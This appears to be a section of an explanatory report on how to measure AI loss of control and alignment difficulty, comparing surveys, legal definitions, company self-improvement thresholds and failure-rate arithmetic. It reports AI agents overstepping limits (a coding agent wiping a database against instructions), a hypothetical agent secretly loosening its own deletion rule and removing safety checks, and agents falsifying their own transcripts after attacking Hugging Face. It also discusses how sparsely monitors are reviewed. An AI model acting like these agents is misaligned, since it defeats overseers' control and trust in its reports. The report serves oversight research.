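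### What surveys of experts add

Experts disagree about the difficulty, and their answers depend heavily on the question asked. When the research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2023, most rated the alignment problem as harder than other problems in AI. Half also put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power at 5% or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part because he thought many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective.

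Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports another survey of AI researchers, in which only 3% raised existential risk. More mentioned malicious use (11%) and misinformation (9%), and more than 3% worried about controlling future advanced AI. The two surveys are compatible, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% when asked for a number and still name other worries first. Neither figure measures difficulty directly, because a forecast of catastrophe also depends on how much effort people will make and how soon powerful systems will arrive.

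*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who saw summaries of one another's answers between rounds. According to an AI-written summary of their comments on AI that pursues its own goals, several experts doubted that current measures would be enough. One expected them to reduce the risk "by a relatively small amount". The summary doesn't give the number of experts who agreed.

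### How much control has been lost

Official definitions of loss of control differ so much that the same event can count under one and not another. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), also of Apollo Research, compare several of them. The table includes the newer wording of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*:

| Source | What counts as loss of control |
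|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model |
| US bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal | An AI system breaks its rules, changes its safety constraints without authorisation or resists shutdown, among other things |
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it |
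| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible |

Stix and colleagues mention a coding agent that wiped a company's database despite instructions not to change anything. This arguably counts as loss of control under the EU definition, since the user could not reliably direct the agent. It doesn't count under either version of the international report, because people could easily regain control. The 2026 version also settles whether a case with a very costly recovery would count, which Stix and colleagues had found unclear in the 2025 version.

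One proposal divides loss of control into three degrees instead of giving it a single definition. A deviation causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and can be contained only with difficulty. Strict loss of control is permanent and has the most severe consequences possible, such as human extinction.

To draw the boundaries, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of loss of control, but only 12 had enough detail to estimate the economic cost. They set the line between a deviation and bounded loss of control at a cost of about $1.4 billion. They got this figure by adjusting for inflation the $1 billion threshold that a 2011 US government risk assessment used to classify a cyberattack on data as a national event.

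They convert costs to a score from 0 to 100:

*score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴).*

On this scale, human extinction counts as a loss of $550 trillion. A loss of $10 million scores 47, and one of $1.4 billion scores 62. Each tenfold increase in the loss adds 6.8 points.

The playbook's chart has separate axes for severity and persistence (how hard the harm is to stop), but Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for both. The chart therefore can't show that an expensive accident was stopped in an hour or that a cheap one lasted a year. The playbook's 12 scenarios start at $30 billion, so none is a deviation, the category that would include most everyday failures. Stix and colleagues accept that cost is an imperfect measure and say their boundaries are not exact.

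These problems affect the label that Pistillo and colleagues gave to the incidents of 2026. If the test is actual damage, an incident must have cost about $1.4 billion to count as bounded loss of control. But they define the term as events that "could" significantly affect homeland security, so potential damage also counts. A break-in that did little harm could then have the same label as one that cost billions.

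### How far a system can improve itself

If an AI system is helping to build its successor, damage is a late sign of trouble. Anthropic uses a scale, also adopted by Pistillo and colleagues, that rates AI's autonomy in AI research. It runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. At AL3, AI does large pieces of the work under close human direction. Anthropic rates more than 90% of its research and development at AL3 or above, including the roughly one quarter that Claude leads.

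Pistillo and colleagues think that who checks the work and who makes the decisions matter at least as much as who does the work. They call the gradual transfer of all three jobs to AI agents "handoff". Handoff is complete when agents build their successors without human direction, review or authorisation. Pistillo and colleagues say companies expect this in 2027 or 2028. People still make the most important decisions, such as whether to release a model.

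AI systems have taken over much more of the checking. Anthropic's automatic monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, of which people read roughly 50. If the monitors flag one or two records in every thousand, agents produce 50 to 100 million records a week, and people read at most one in a million. A small sample can still be useful if it contains the worst cases, but people then depend on AI systems to find those cases.

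The large AI companies have set thresholds for self-improvement that are supposed to trigger extra precautions. They revise these policies often. In 2025 the main thresholds were:

| Policy | Threshold | What the company said it would do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025, "High" | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Strengthen security |
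| OpenAI, April 2025, "Critical" | AI research is fully automated, as shown by a superhuman AI researcher or by a new generation of models in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025, acceleration | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Strengthen security and review the safety case before wide use |
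| Google DeepMind, September 2025, automation | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | The same, with stricter security |
| Anthropic, 2025, lower threshold | The model can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher | Strengthen security and make a written case that it has dealt with the risks of misalignment |
| Anthropic, 2025, upper threshold | The model can dramatically accelerate the growth of AI capability | Strengthen security further |

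By November 2026 Anthropic's policy referred to "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Pistillo and colleagues report that the company said it might soon meet this definition. Anthropic has used a sustained doubling of its pace of progress as the test, a much lower threshold than OpenAI's fivefold speed-up. DeepMind uses the word "substantially" without quantifying it.

METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before. Whether that meets a threshold depends on how the threshold is worded. At that pace, work that used to take ten months takes a little over five, which is close to a doubling, but OpenAI's fivefold test would require it to take two. AI itself accounts for the increase from about 1.2 times the old pace to 1.9 times, a factor of only about 1.6.

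A company can confirm a sustained change of pace only by waiting. If progress became five times faster, three months of observation would see as much progress as 15 months did before. Tests of a model's abilities give an earlier warning, but it is harder to define what counts as replacing a researcher.

Some scientists want international limits instead of company policies. In March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety and proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. In September 2025, a wider appeal, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, asked governments to agree on binding limits by the end of 2026. It gave unapproved self-improvement as a possible example.

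The Beijing proposal is hard to apply. Taken literally, it forbids a customer service agent from saving a useful note to its own memory, which many products already allow. If it covers only new models, companies could say they comply because their managers approve each one. Approval may also mean little. Pistillo and colleagues quote a company's admission that its teams may accept code changes "they don't fully understand". A workable red line would have to specify which changes need approval and what the person approving them must know.

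### How often failure is acceptable

Other dangerous industries set numerical limits on failure. Engels and colleagues, who ran the oversight games, cite US limits of one fatality per 100,000 flight hours for aircraft and one case of core damage per 10,000 years for a nuclear reactor. The aviation limit is far looser than the target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours that Rabanser and colleagues cite. The two aviation figures probably count different things, perhaps all fatal accidents in the first and failures of an aircraft's design in the second. Anyone who adapts such a limit for AI has to decide what counts as a failure and whether to count by the hour, the task or the year.

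Max Tegmark, one of the researchers behind the oversight games, wants developers to calculate the probability that a very powerful AI will escape human control. He and his colleagues call this the Compton constant, after the physicist Arthur Compton. According to a story that may not be true, Compton supported the first nuclear test because he and others had estimated the chance that it would ignite the atmosphere at less than 3 in 100,000.

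If developers repeat the risk, the probability for one round isn't enough. Let p be the chance of permanently losing control in each round of oversight, and τ the time between rounds. The control half-life is the time after which the chance of still being in control has fallen to 50%:

*half-life = τ × log(1/2) / log(1 − p).*

| Chance of failure per round | Half-life with a round every day | Half-life with a round every year |
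|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 6.6 days | 6.6 years |
| 1 in 100 | 69 days | 69 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 19 years | 6,900 years |

People can therefore reduce the risk by running fewer rounds as well as by making each round safer. With one round a day, meeting the nuclear limit of 1 in 10,000 per year would require a failure rate of no more than about 1 in 3.7 million rounds. Testers would need about 11 million rounds without a failure to show this with 95% confidence.

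Nobody can yet calculate p for a real system. Engels and colleagues cite estimates that vary enormously. The AI researcher Yann LeCun considers the chance negligible, Amodei puts it at 10–20%, and Alan Turing and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton considered loss of control the default outcome. Even 10% is more than 3,000 times Compton's supposed limit. Physicists could calculate how nuclear reactions would behave in air, but AI researchers have no comparable theory of how a system might escape. The games provide a method for estimating p, and their failure rates were far above any of these limits. But they involved weaker models that were told to misbehave, so a figure calculated from them would look more precise than it is.

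Someone also has to choose the limit. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), most of the national security experts surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate to keep pursuing global AI leadership. This finding doesn't give engineers a numerical limit to design to.

### One agent on every scale

Suppose a company's coding agent has to ask a person before it deletes any files. To finish its work sooner, it adds an exception for "temporary" files to its own instructions and tells nobody. Three weeks later an engineer notices that some customer records are missing and restores the old rule in ten minutes.

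| Scale | Where this agent falls | Whether anyone could measure it today |
|---|---|---|
| Olah, Anthropic and Martin | Unclear from one case. The problem looks easy if ordinary retraining stops the behaviour, and harder if the agent stops only when it thinks someone is watching | No, though a failed method rules out the easiest levels |
| EU code of practice | Arguably loss of control, since the company could not rely on the agent to follow its rule | Partly, because the code's definition sets no level of reliability |
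| US bill | Loss of control from the first unauthorised edit | Yes, if the company records every edit |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Not loss of control, since the repair was cheap | Yes, but only once someone has tried to repair it |
| Apollo's three degrees | A deviation, unless the losses reach about $1.4 billion | Roughly, from the cost |
| Company thresholds for self-improvement | Below all of them, since a weaker rule doesn't make the agent a better researcher | Partly, from tests and the pace of research |
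| Beijing red line | A breach if it covers every change without approval, but perhaps not if it covers only improvements | Yes, once someone defines "improve" |
| Acceptable failure rate | One failure among an unknown number of tasks | Yes for common failures, no for very rare ones |

The scales differ most in how early they count something as a problem. The US bill counts a system's modification of itself, even if nothing has gone wrong yet, while Apollo's degrees depend on the damage done. The bill's test would flag a great many minor cases, but it is more useful as a warning.

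The difference matters more if the same agent writes training code for the next model. It might then remove a safety check, and the successor could inherit the fault. Pistillo and colleagues call this a "misalignment cycle", because each misaligned generation could build a more capable one. On the day of the edit, there would be no damage and research would be no faster. The agent would not register on Apollo's degrees or the companies' tests of research pace, even though this version of the mistake is much more dangerous than losing some customer records.

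Companies could now record how many changes agents make to their own rules, how many of those a person approved, how long the others went unnoticed and how much effort each took to reverse. None of these measures the overall difficulty of control, and they don't fit the formal models well enough to locate a tipping point. They would at least show whether people take more or less time to notice changes as agents make more of them. Agents must not be able to edit the records, since some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified parts of their own transcripts.
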